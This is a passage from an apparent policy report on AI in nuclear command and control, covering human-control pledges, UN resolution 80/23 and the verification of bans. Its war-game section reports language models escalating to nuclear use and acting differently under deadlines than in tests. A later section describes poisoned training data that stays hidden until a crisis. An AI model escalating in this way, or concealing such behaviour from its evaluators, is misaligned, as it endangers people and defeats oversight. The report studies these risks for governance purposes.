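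Two accidents in 2003 provide some direct and discouraging evidence about trained crews. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Scharre pointed out that humans were in the loop both times. Two accidents are too few to establish a rate, but they show that training and nominal control do not always prevent such errors.

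### What language models did in a simulated crisis

A language model in nuclear command would be more likely to advise on what to do than to detect missiles. The King's College London study behind the widely quoted 95 percent figure is relevant to that advisory role. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

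On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic strikes, or worse | Games that reached all-out nuclear war |
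|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The simulation included random accidents that made a nuclear action more severe than the player had intended. These accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, while Gemini's only all-out war was deliberate.

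The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. No humans played under the same rules, so it is unclear how much of the 95 percent is due to the models rather than the game. People told to win might also have used nuclear weapons often.

Payne's results on deadlines are more useful for judging decision support. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent. A missile warning always comes with a deadline, so an evaluator who tested a model only in scenarios without one might certify it as cautious and then see it recommend escalation in a real crisis. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully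 separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

This study doesn't show how an officer would respond to a model's advice, or that a model which escalates when it plays a president would also escalate when it drafts options for one. Payne himself says that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Nazir and Imtiaz claim too much when they write that the simulation "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo". The models treated all-out nuclear war as a line to avoid, though they drew the line much higher than governments have since 1945. GPT-5.2 also kept trying to limit its strikes to military targets.

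Payne cites two war-game studies from 2024 that had similar results with older models. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate, and Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Unlike Payne's study, Lamparth's compared models with humans, but we can't learn much about current models from ones that old.

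### Why fewer false alarms might not mean less risk

Some invented numbers show how better software and human trust could interact. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Then

share of alerts that are real = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

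Suppose that AI cuts false alarms tenfold and detects real attacks as well as before. About 9 percent of alerts would then be real. That is a large improvement, but the people who review the alerts may also become more willing to believe them. Suppose they used to accept 1 percent of false alarms as real attacks, and accept 10 percent with the more reliable system.

| Over 100,000 days (about 274 years) | Without AI | With AI |
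|---|---|---|
| Real attacks detected | About 1 | About 1 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | About 1% | About 9% |
| Share of false alarms that reviewers accept | 1% | 10% |
| False alarms accepted | 1 | 1 |

If AI cuts the number of false alarms but reviewers' error rate rises by the same factor, the number of false alarms presented to the leader as real attacks stays the same. AI reduces that number only if the error rate rises by a smaller factor.

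The tenfold rise in wrongly accepted alarms is an assumption, and no experiment has measured anything like it in a warning crew. The rates Horowitz and Kahn found vary much less, from 16 to 25 percent, but that variation is between people with different backgrounds, not between the same people before and after their equipment improved.

This can happen even when reviewers are careful. They can reasonably believe an alert on weaker supporting evidence when it is about ten times as likely to be real. Telling crews to be sceptical may therefore achieve little. Keeping the American rule that a second kind of sensor must confirm an alert would do more, because the rule applies however good the first system's record is.

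Frequent false alarms are also dangerous because a crew that sees 100 of them may learn to dismiss a real one. After the 1979 incident, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. AI would reduce this problem but make crews more likely to believe a false alarm when one occurred.

The example also assumes that every day is alike. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack on a given day to 1 in 100, about 91 percent of alerts on such days would be real, even with the older system. A false alarm would be much harder to dismiss, and might not raise the doubts that came easily in November 1979.

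### Better detection and more time

The two speakers in the January 2025 debate differed mainly about information. Sarah Mineiro wanted AI in nearly all of NC3, except for automated weapons release without a human on the loop. She argued that machines are good at recognizing patterns and departures from them, and that AI already processes images and signals for missile warning. She expected AI to save time, giving the president longer to decide. She also wanted AI for war-gaming and planning, which happen long before any alarm.

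The historical alarms only partly support her. A classifier trained on many images of sunlit clouds might have rejected the false launches of 1983. In 1980, a simple rule that flagged impossible jumps in the missile count would have helped, without any machine learning. In 1979, a better classifier might have made no difference, because the tape's data looked like a real attack, as Lin points out.

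Scharre replied that nuclear command has no tolerance for failure, so an AI system that is right 80 or 90 percent of the time would not be good enough, even if it might be useful for reading X-rays. He did not object to using AI to design computer chips, because he distinguished the wider nuclear enterprise from the decisions themselves.

Scharre's standard is hard to apply to early warning because the existing system does not meet it either. If AI produced fewer errors than the current software and crews kept checking it, rejecting it for being imperfect would leave the country with more errors. He is more persuasive about failures that would appear only in a crisis. An enemy could corrupt the training data so that the system behaved normally until then, and years of good results would not reveal the tampering.

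Better discrimination can also lead to missed attacks, because a filter that discards more harmless signals may also discard the signal of a real missile. If detection fell from 99 to 95 percent, the chance of missing an attack would be five times as high. Su and colleagues note that states fear such misses as well as false alarms, and that this fear may lead them to adopt AI faster and more widely. A commander who worries most about a missed attack will want the filter to let more doubtful signals through, which would bring back some of the false alarms.

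The extra time is less certain than the extra accuracy. A minute saved in detection may not reach the leader, because staff may use it to prepare more options. Nazir and Imtiaz favour a design called "default-to-delay", in which anomalous data slow the system down instead of speeding up the alarm. This would have suited the 1980 incident. Under launch on warning, however, any delay shortens the few minutes the leader has to decide, and an attacker could deliberately create anomalies to cause one. The design is much safer for a state that can absorb an attack and retaliate later, which fits Herbert Lin's principle that the risks of AI depend on a state's nuclear posture.

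### Intelligence from outside nuclear command

Leaders draw on more than missile-warning systems to understand a crisis. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that AI in ordinary military and intelligence work may influence nuclear decisions more than people realize. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, considers machine launch a well-understood danger that is relatively easy to forbid. He worries more about false confidence in the information leaders receive.

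The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other networks and sensors feed into them. Shanahan's examples include the image-recognition software of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and language models that help staff analyse a mission. Suppose the image software labels a column of trucks as mobile missile launchers. An analyst uses a language model to summarize the day's reports, and the summary includes the claim that the rival is dispersing its nuclear forces. A briefer repeats this claim to the president an hour before an ambiguous radar warning. The president would then be more inclined to believe the warning, and possibly nobody in the room would know that AI had contributed to that belief.

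Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, but regarded indirect integration, through systems next to NC3, as "all but certain". Mineiro had said eight months earlier that AI was already in use throughout NC3. Much of the disagreement is probably because they define AI differently, since her examples included signal processing and the design of computer chips.

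Conventional targeting could also start a nuclear crisis by itself. Agahi describes how the US military used AI to identify targets much faster in the 2026 war with Iran. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but India and Pakistan do. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, an Indian officer claimed 94 percent accuracy for an AI targeting system in the May 2025 conflict. If that meant 6 percent of the targets were wrong, about one strike in 17 would hit something unintended. One such strike on a missile unit that can carry both nuclear and conventional warheads might look like an attempt to disarm the other side. The claim is unverified, and it is not clear what the officer was measuring, but the danger does not depend on the exact figure.

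False information can also reach leaders through the news. Nazir and Imtiaz report that during the same conflict, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. A ban on AI in nuclear command would not apply to whoever made the recording.

Su and colleagues also warn of non-nuclear weapons that use AI to attack a rival's command systems. Even a state without nuclear weapons might be able to disable part of a nuclear-armed state's warning network. The victim would have to decide, with less information than usual, whether this was the start of a nuclear attack.

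### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Shanahan shares Kimball's worry that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers that a state relies on for retaliation, and considers this prospect especially destabilizing.

An attacker would have to find nearly everything. If a state has *k* submarines at sea and its rival has an independent chance *p* of locating each one, then

chance of locating all of them = *p*ᵏ

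With four submarines and a 50 percent chance of finding each, the rival would locate all four only about 6 percent of the time. At 90 percent, it would locate all four about 66 percent of the time. It would still have to destroy each submarine before it could fire. A state with a single submarine at sea would be much more exposed, since the rival's chance of finding it is *p*.

Shanahan treats reliable submarine tracking as hypothetical. States keep their ability to track submarines secret, so a rival has to guess how good it is and may assume the worst. Fear of being tracked could therefore cause harm before the technology works. Su and colleagues expect that a state in this position might build more kinds of nuclear weapons, automate more of its forces, or adopt launch on warning.

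Under launch on warning, the danger again lies in the information, because a false alarm becomes more dangerous even if the state's own warning system contains no AI. Banning AI from nuclear command would not help, because the AI that caused the problem belongs to the rival's conventional forces. Limits on tracking submarines might help, but navies also hunt submarines for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, so they would be reluctant to accept such limits.

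### Whether a wider ban could cover the information

Supporters of prohibition can reply that if the danger lies in the information, the ban should extend to decision support. A broader ban would fit their reliability argument and cover the general who accepts a computer's top three targets. American officers have already promised human involvement in both "informing" and executing the president's nuclear decisions. But decision support includes uses with very different risks, which complicates a broader ban.

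The value of banning AI from filtering sensor data depends on how much the filter changes reviewers' behaviour. In the illustration, the rise in trust exactly cancels the fall in false alarms, so a ban would make no difference to the number of false alarms that people accept. If trust rose only fivefold, a ban would double that number. If it rose twentyfold, a ban would halve it. Militaries could estimate how much trust would rise by testing crews with realistic false alerts, and it would make sense to do this before banning or installing the filter.

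A ban is easier to defend for software used to advise a leader on whether an attack is under way or how to respond. No one can test such software against real nuclear attacks, Payne's results suggest that a deadline may change a model's behaviour completely, and there is little evidence of any benefit. A rule could allow the use of AI to identify objects but forbid its use to assess an enemy's intentions or propose nuclear strikes. This would restrict much more than a ban on machine launch, without requiring states to dismantle their radars.

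The boundary between identification and judgement would still be hard to apply. Nazir and Imtiaz imagine an official who receives an AI assessment that a launch is 94 percent probable, with no way to reconstruct the reasoning. That assessment could count as either an identification or a judgement. Similarly, an official who sees 200 objects on a screen, each with a high score, would conclude that an attack is under way even if the software never uses the word "attack". Drafters could require the display to show the raw data from each sensor separately, but that is the kind of design standard that advocates of shaping adoption want.

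Even a ban on all AI in decision support would not cover intelligence prepared elsewhere. An analyst may use a language model and then write a conclusion in her own words. To prevent that, governments would have to keep AI out of much of their intelligence work, far beyond nuclear command.

To address this problem, Shanahan wants officials to say explicitly when generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He also wants studies of how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, and he allows that they might show a need for outright bans in some places. Disclosure would be less burdensome than a ban, but every office that handles a report would have to record its use of AI routinely because, as Shanahan warns, there may be no time to ask about it in a real crisis.

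## What nuclear-armed states have accepted

A rule that covered the information behind a launch would require much more of governments than a rule about the launch itself. Their statements, votes and laws give some idea of how far they would go. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from July 2026. It lists nothing from Israel or North Korea. The wording of the seven endorsements differs mainly on whether a person must control only the choice to use the weapons or also the information that leads to it.

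### Deciding, informing and executing

In January 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted Washington to hold separate talks with Russia and China about how AI might affect stability in a crisis. The proposed pledge requires a human only at the point of authorization, so a president who ordered a strike because of a machine's warning of incoming missiles would satisfy it.

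In June 2022, the British government promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This promise explicitly leaves room for AI in those systems. Two months later, in a joint paper for that year's NPT review conference, Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use.

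"Informing" covers the sensors, the assessment and the briefing, and "executing" covers transmitting the order and the crews who carry it out. So three nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay involved in decision support, which a ban on machine launch would not require. How much this commits them to depends on what counts as "critical". For example, software might discard a radar return that no operator ever sees, and it is unclear whether that action is critical to informing the president. Each government can decide for itself because, as the Arms Control Association notes, states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations.

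The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 restated the promise as keeping a human "in the loop" for all such critical actions, whether the president is starting or ending nuclear use. But the Pentagon's 2012 definition of that phrase concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorize specific targets, so it helps little in deciding what the phrase means when software merges sensor data or summarizes a threat.

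The table applies four wordings literally to three imaginary systems. Governments may read their own words differently.

| Wording | Computer that launches by itself | Software that discards radar returns unseen | AI that writes the leader's only briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (US–China statement, 2024) | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions (US, UK and France, 2022) | Forbidden | Depends on what is critical | Forbidden unless people control its preparation |
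| "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions (US law, fiscal year 2025) | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Human "control and oversight" over nuclear command systems (UN resolution 80/23, 2025) | Forbidden | Depends on what counts as oversight | Depends on what counts as oversight |

### What China declined and what it accepted

The United States first tried to bring other countries into the promise through its 2023 political declaration on military AI, but it later removed the nuclear passage, as Kimball has pointed out. American policy did not change, because the 2022 posture review still applied, but joining the final declaration did not commit other states to anything on nuclear weapons.

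Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, then told reporters that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. He suggested that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT, would be a good group to adopt the rule.

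At the September 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint for Action, but China did not. The Blueprint repeated the broad 2022 language about "informing and executing" almost word for word. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Within two months, China did not endorse a promise about information but agreed to one about the decision. The wording may not have been the reason, since the Blueprint dealt with much besides nuclear weapons and a meeting of two presidents is very different from a summit with dozens of delegations. Still, China's later language has also left out information. In a November 2025 white paper, its government called it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that people control all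 relevant weapons systems, to prevent unauthorized actions. A Chinese leader who relied entirely on an AI assessment would still meet the requirement to take ultimate responsibility.

### American law and the 2026 reports

Congress put a version of the rule into section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The section is in one sense the firmest of the American texts, since a president cannot repeal it alone, but it is also among the narrowest. It covers executing a decision but not informing it, so it does not address how the president reached the decision. It is also only a statement of what "should" happen, whereas Markey's bill would have cut off funding. A Senate committee's draft of a later defence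 act included a ban on AI launch decisions, which would be stronger if it became law.

The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026, in its national report to the NPT review conference. It said that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The phrase "in all cases" sounds stricter than the 2022 version, but the new text no longer calls for a human in the loop for *all actions* critical to informing the president. An official could therefore argue that one analyst at the end of an automated process satisfies it. The change may be unintentional, but it would matter in a future dispute over the text.

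France's report to the same conference referred to the 2022 commitment. Russia's report included a newer statement that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", according to an unofficial translation quoted by the Arms Control Association. It added that this included strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders.

Russia has therefore now made a public commitment to human control, though it has committed itself to less than the others have. The sentence does not mention AI, and a "decisive role" would still allow machines to do nearly everything else. It is unclear whether the commitment rules out Perimeter, which passes authority to duty officers once the top leaders are dead. Such a system is hard to reconcile with strict oversight by those leaders, but a Russian official could reply that they exercise their oversight when they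 switch it on.

The conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). An agreed final document could have turned these separate reports into one commitment by all NPT members. Without it, each report is a government's account of its own conduct, which it can reword in the next report.

### Russia's objection to undefined terms

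In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia explained why it resists more detailed rules on military AI. It accepted human control over weapons that use AI as "an important constraint" and said that responsibility for using force rests with a human decision-maker. But it opposed putting several popular terms into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. These terms included "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", as well as predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

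Russia's objection is reasonable, since Markey's bill had to define "meaningful". The American promise about "critical" actions is similarly vague, and Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no clearer.

Russia's objection is a bigger problem for shaping adoption than for a narrow ban. A rule that no nuclear weapon may be launched without a human order does not need most of the terms on Russia's list, but a test standard does, because evaluators try to measure reliability and traceability. Technical experts could define those qualities by a test score or a record of data. Offering Russia such definitions would be a fair way to find out whether vagueness is its real concern, though it might then object to the measurements instead.

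### India and Pakistan

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". He said that India supports the principle that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Both statements concern decisions, so India's position is closer to the US–China wording than to the Western wording.

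India also told the committee that it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into multilateral legal arrangements. This suggests that it does not reject binding nuclear rules if they apply equally to all states.

Pakistan has gone further than India on paper, since it endorsed the 2024 Blueprint, including its language on informing decisions. In a separate submission to the UN, it supported "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. This commitment may be hard to keep if, as its prime minister's adviser claimed, Pakistan has less than a minute to assess an incoming cruise missile. The people who inform its leaders would then have very little time to exercise control.

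### What the General Assembly demanded

On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. Mexico had led the drafting, and United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the record of the draft, names Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. The final text is in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It has four operative paragraphs, and the first three apply until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons:

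1. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that integrate AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies and doctrines "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" two things. AI-enabled command systems will remain subject to human control and oversight, and they "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks those states to inform relevant forums, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, about these measures and how they implement them.
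3. It stresses an urgent need to develop common understandings, confidence-building measures and other appropriate measures to ensure human control and oversight. States are to do this in existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

The Assembly's text does not forbid AI in nuclear command systems. In the first paragraph, the Assembly assumes that some of these systems will contain AI and asks for people to control them. The clause in the second paragraph about systems that initiate decisions by themselves comes closest to a ban, but the Assembly only urges states to follow it. The rest of the text is meant to shape how states adopt AI, through published doctrine, shared definitions and voluntary reports. "Human control and oversight" covers the whole command system, so it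 is broader than the Biden–Xi wording, but the Assembly did not define it. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the five that the treaty recognizes, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could say that the second paragraph is not addressed to them.

The resolution is not legally binding, and Mexico kept its demands modest. Mexico's delegate, presenting the draft, said it proposed no new mechanism or process and would not affect the budget, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the text's ambition, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back" (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

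### Who voted against it, and why

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly then adopted the draft by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic was the additional opponent, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

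No nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

| State | Broadest wording it has endorsed | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Against |
| Russia | Human judgment has a "decisive role" | Against |
| China | The decision to use nuclear weapons, and control of relevant weapons systems | Abstained |
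| India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Pakistan | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Abstained |
| Israel, North Korea | None listed by the Arms Control Association | Against |

In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement, the three Western states gave one reason for opposing the resolution: it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The resolution demanded human control, which the states reaffirmed in the same paragraph by repeating their own promise about informing and executing decisions.

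The complaint describes the text accurately. The only benefits of AI that the Assembly recognized were for disarmament, such as verifying that states have eliminated weapons. The text contains nothing about better early warning or more time for leaders to decide. Some states without nuclear weapons raised similar concerns. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted yes but said the text could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also thought one passage might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents.

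According to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Russia argued that the Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. They say that China abstained, although its reasoning was much like that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan objected that the resolution missed dangers outside nuclear command and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and how much they disclose. The first objection fits Shanahan's worry about AI in conventional targeting and intelligence. The second is a reason for Pakistan to avoid publishing its own procedures.

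Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-weapon states also opposed the resolution because it could create expectations about how states should behave, even without legal force. Two votes from the same day give this some support. The Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, and Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. They were evidently willing to let the UN discuss AI in warfare, but not to support this text on nuclear command. The United States opposed both resolutions. It had supported the general one a year earlier, but now said that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN "would be a gross violation of national sovereignty".

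The other vote was on a resolution supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which passed by 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions. The AI resolution had about as many supporters but only a fifth as many opponents. At least 36 states that voted against the treaty resolution, including Japan, did not vote against the AI resolution. Many governments that reject a ban on nuclear weapons apparently did not want to be seen opposing human control over them. Zimbabwe (2025), which supported the AI resolution, said that its vote did not authorise any use of nuclear weapons, even under human control.

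### The year after the resolution

Governments discussed military AI in more places in 2026 but committed to little. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the final text of that year's military AI summit in Spain, though the United States had supported the broad nuclear wording at the 2024 summit. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN members and outside organizations met in Geneva in June for an informal exchange on military AI, the first under UN auspices.

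The United States and China made more progress with each other. In September, after President Trump met Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes the plan as an alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security. This is a confidence-building measure, so it is a way of shaping how AI is adopted rather than a ban. The channel could help if a malfunctioning AI system set off a false alarm, provided the people running the channel could reach their nuclear commands within minutes. But it adds nothing to what either country promised about nuclear decisions in 2024.

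The First Committee returned to the subject in October, as the Assembly had decided. India made its statement there, and Pakistan warned that AI was already identifying targets in war zones. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control, while the United States said that the UN was the wrong place to debate "superintelligence in the military domain". Press coverage of the session describes speeches on AI in nuclear command and mentions no second vote, though that does not rule one out. Mexico had not dropped the matter, and one of its diplomats spoke about AI in nuclear weapons systems at a forum covered in December by *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026).

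Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told reporters in October that all five NPT nuclear-weapon states have also helped to fund a new centre on AI, peace and security at the institute. Their funding shows that Russia and the United States will support some UN work on military AI while voting against resolutions on it, although paying for a forum costs a government little and doesn't commit it to anything.

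### Agreement on a minimal rule, or words that cost nothing

A hopeful reader would point out how widely governments have accepted that a person should decide on nuclear use, including rivals that agree on almost nothing else about nuclear weapons. The American promise also survived a change of president. The Trump administration reversed the US vote on military AI at the UN and stayed out of the summit text in Spain, yet it kept the commitment to a human in the loop in its report to the NPT conference. This suggests the promise was more than a diplomatic habit of the Biden years. Russia and India have both said more on the subject in 2026 than they are known to have said before. Mennesson and Harjani see resolution 80/23 as a reference point from which more detailed norms could develop.

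A sceptic would answer that no government is known to have cancelled or changed a weapons programme because of these statements, that most of the states never intended to do what they promised not to do, and that each interprets the terms for itself. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states were not holding talks in mid-2026 on how to put the principle into practice. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

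The vote on resolution 80/23 is the best evidence for choosing between these views, because it is the only time outsiders have asked for more than a statement. The Assembly wanted governments to publish doctrine, put it into operation and tell others what they had done. No nuclear-armed state supported that. This favours the sceptic, since it suggests that nuclear-armed states accept such promises only while nobody else has a say in them. But it also means that statements about human control have some consequence, because governments do not usually vote against a text that they expect to have no effect, least of all one that demands what they say they already do.

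Mexico and its partners could test this further by adding a paragraph recognizing that AI might improve early warning or give leaders more time. If Britain or France then supported the resolution, their stated objection about benefits was probably sincere. If they raised a new objection, they would appear to object to any outside rule.

The record suggests that whether nuclear-armed states accept a ban depends less on its scope than on who writes it. Most already accept the content of a narrow ban on machine launch, but none has offered to sign a treaty containing it, and the US has resisted even non-binding UN texts. None visibly supports a ban on AI in decision support. The US, UK and France promise human involvement in informing decisions, but they also complained that the General Assembly undervalued AI, which suggests they are not preparing to give it up.

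Efforts to shape how AI is adopted have done somewhat better than attempts to ban it, mostly through voluntary and bilateral measures such as the US–China channel. Shaping efforts that required many states to agree on technical terms have met the same resistance as bans.

A joint statement by the five permanent members, as Dean suggests, would be a modest next step. They could use the wording that Biden and Xi agreed on, which would require nothing new of the United States, Britain, France or China. Russia would have to move from a "decisive role" for human judgment to human control over the decision itself, a change small enough that a refusal would be informative.

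## How compliance with a ban could be checked

If all five permanent members signed such a statement, each would still have to judge whether the others were keeping to it. States sometimes agree to arms limits without any checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University studied 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found no oversight for 40 percent of the weapons they regulated. But the United States and the Soviet Union wanted checks when they limited their missiles, and researchers studying AI agreements often start from that example.

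### What made missile treaties checkable

Long-range missiles are large and slow to build, and in the 1970s most of them stood in fixed silos that satellites could photograph, so each superpower could count the other's silos without asking permission. Talks on a freeze had failed in 1964, but the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the difference to satellites, which by then had become good enough to check compliance on their own.

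The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was harder to check because the American and Soviet land-based missiles it eliminated travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night, when satellites missed them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how the INF Treaty and the later START treaties handled such weapons. Each state declared the number, types and locations of its limited weapons. The other state then checked the declaration using satellites, radar that followed test flights, and inspectors who mostly took simple measurements. An inspector who found eleven missiles at a base that had declared ten would have caught a violation without knowing how the missiles worked.

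The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons coming from their warheads.

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of these systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though that record would not include violations nobody discovered. He also finds that each strong system grew out of a weaker one. That is discouraging because New START, the last treaty in the series, expired in February 2026, so any effort to extend inspections to nuclear command would have to begin without it.

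### What changes with software

A missile launch centre's console, room and crew can look the same whether or not its software can send the launch signal without the crew. One program might send the signal only after the crew acts, while another might send it if sensors report nuclear explosions and headquarters does not answer. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, makes the same point about drones, where autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that otherwise works by remote control.

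Inspectors can't verify a ban on software by counting, as they can with missiles, because a state can copy a program onto every console it owns, or keep the forbidden version on a disk in a safe and install it in a crisis. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that even if a military let inspectors read its control software and they found nothing wrong, it could upload a modified version soon after they left. He considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself.

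Inspectors also have no equivalent of the neutron detector for AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but would find no physical trace in a data centre that separates permitted from prohibited computation. Some researchers try to work out what a neural network does from its internal structure, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that this work cannot yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

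Development may be easier to notice than the finished software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argue that powerful autonomous weapons need large-scale testing that a state would struggle to conceal. Their argument is convincing for a swarm that must find its own targets in the open. But an automatic launch rule could be much simpler, and a military could test it indoors with simulated signals.

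### What an inspector would have to establish

How difficult the inspector's job is depends on which of the four bans the states have signed.

| Scope of the ban | What an inspector would have to establish | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine launch | No route leads from a sensor or computer to a launch unless a person acts | Launch consoles with their wiring and software, message systems, and every backup command post |
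| AI in decision support | No covered AI filters, assesses or presents what the deciders see | Warning centres, planning staffs and their software, and the origin of the intelligence they use |
| AI anywhere in NC3 | No covered AI runs in any part of the system | Everything listed for the two bans above, plus message routing, cyber defence and maintenance |
| Uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons | No craft without a crew carries a nuclear weapon or has the fittings for one | Bases, hangars and shipyards, with a radiation detector when a craft looks suspicious |

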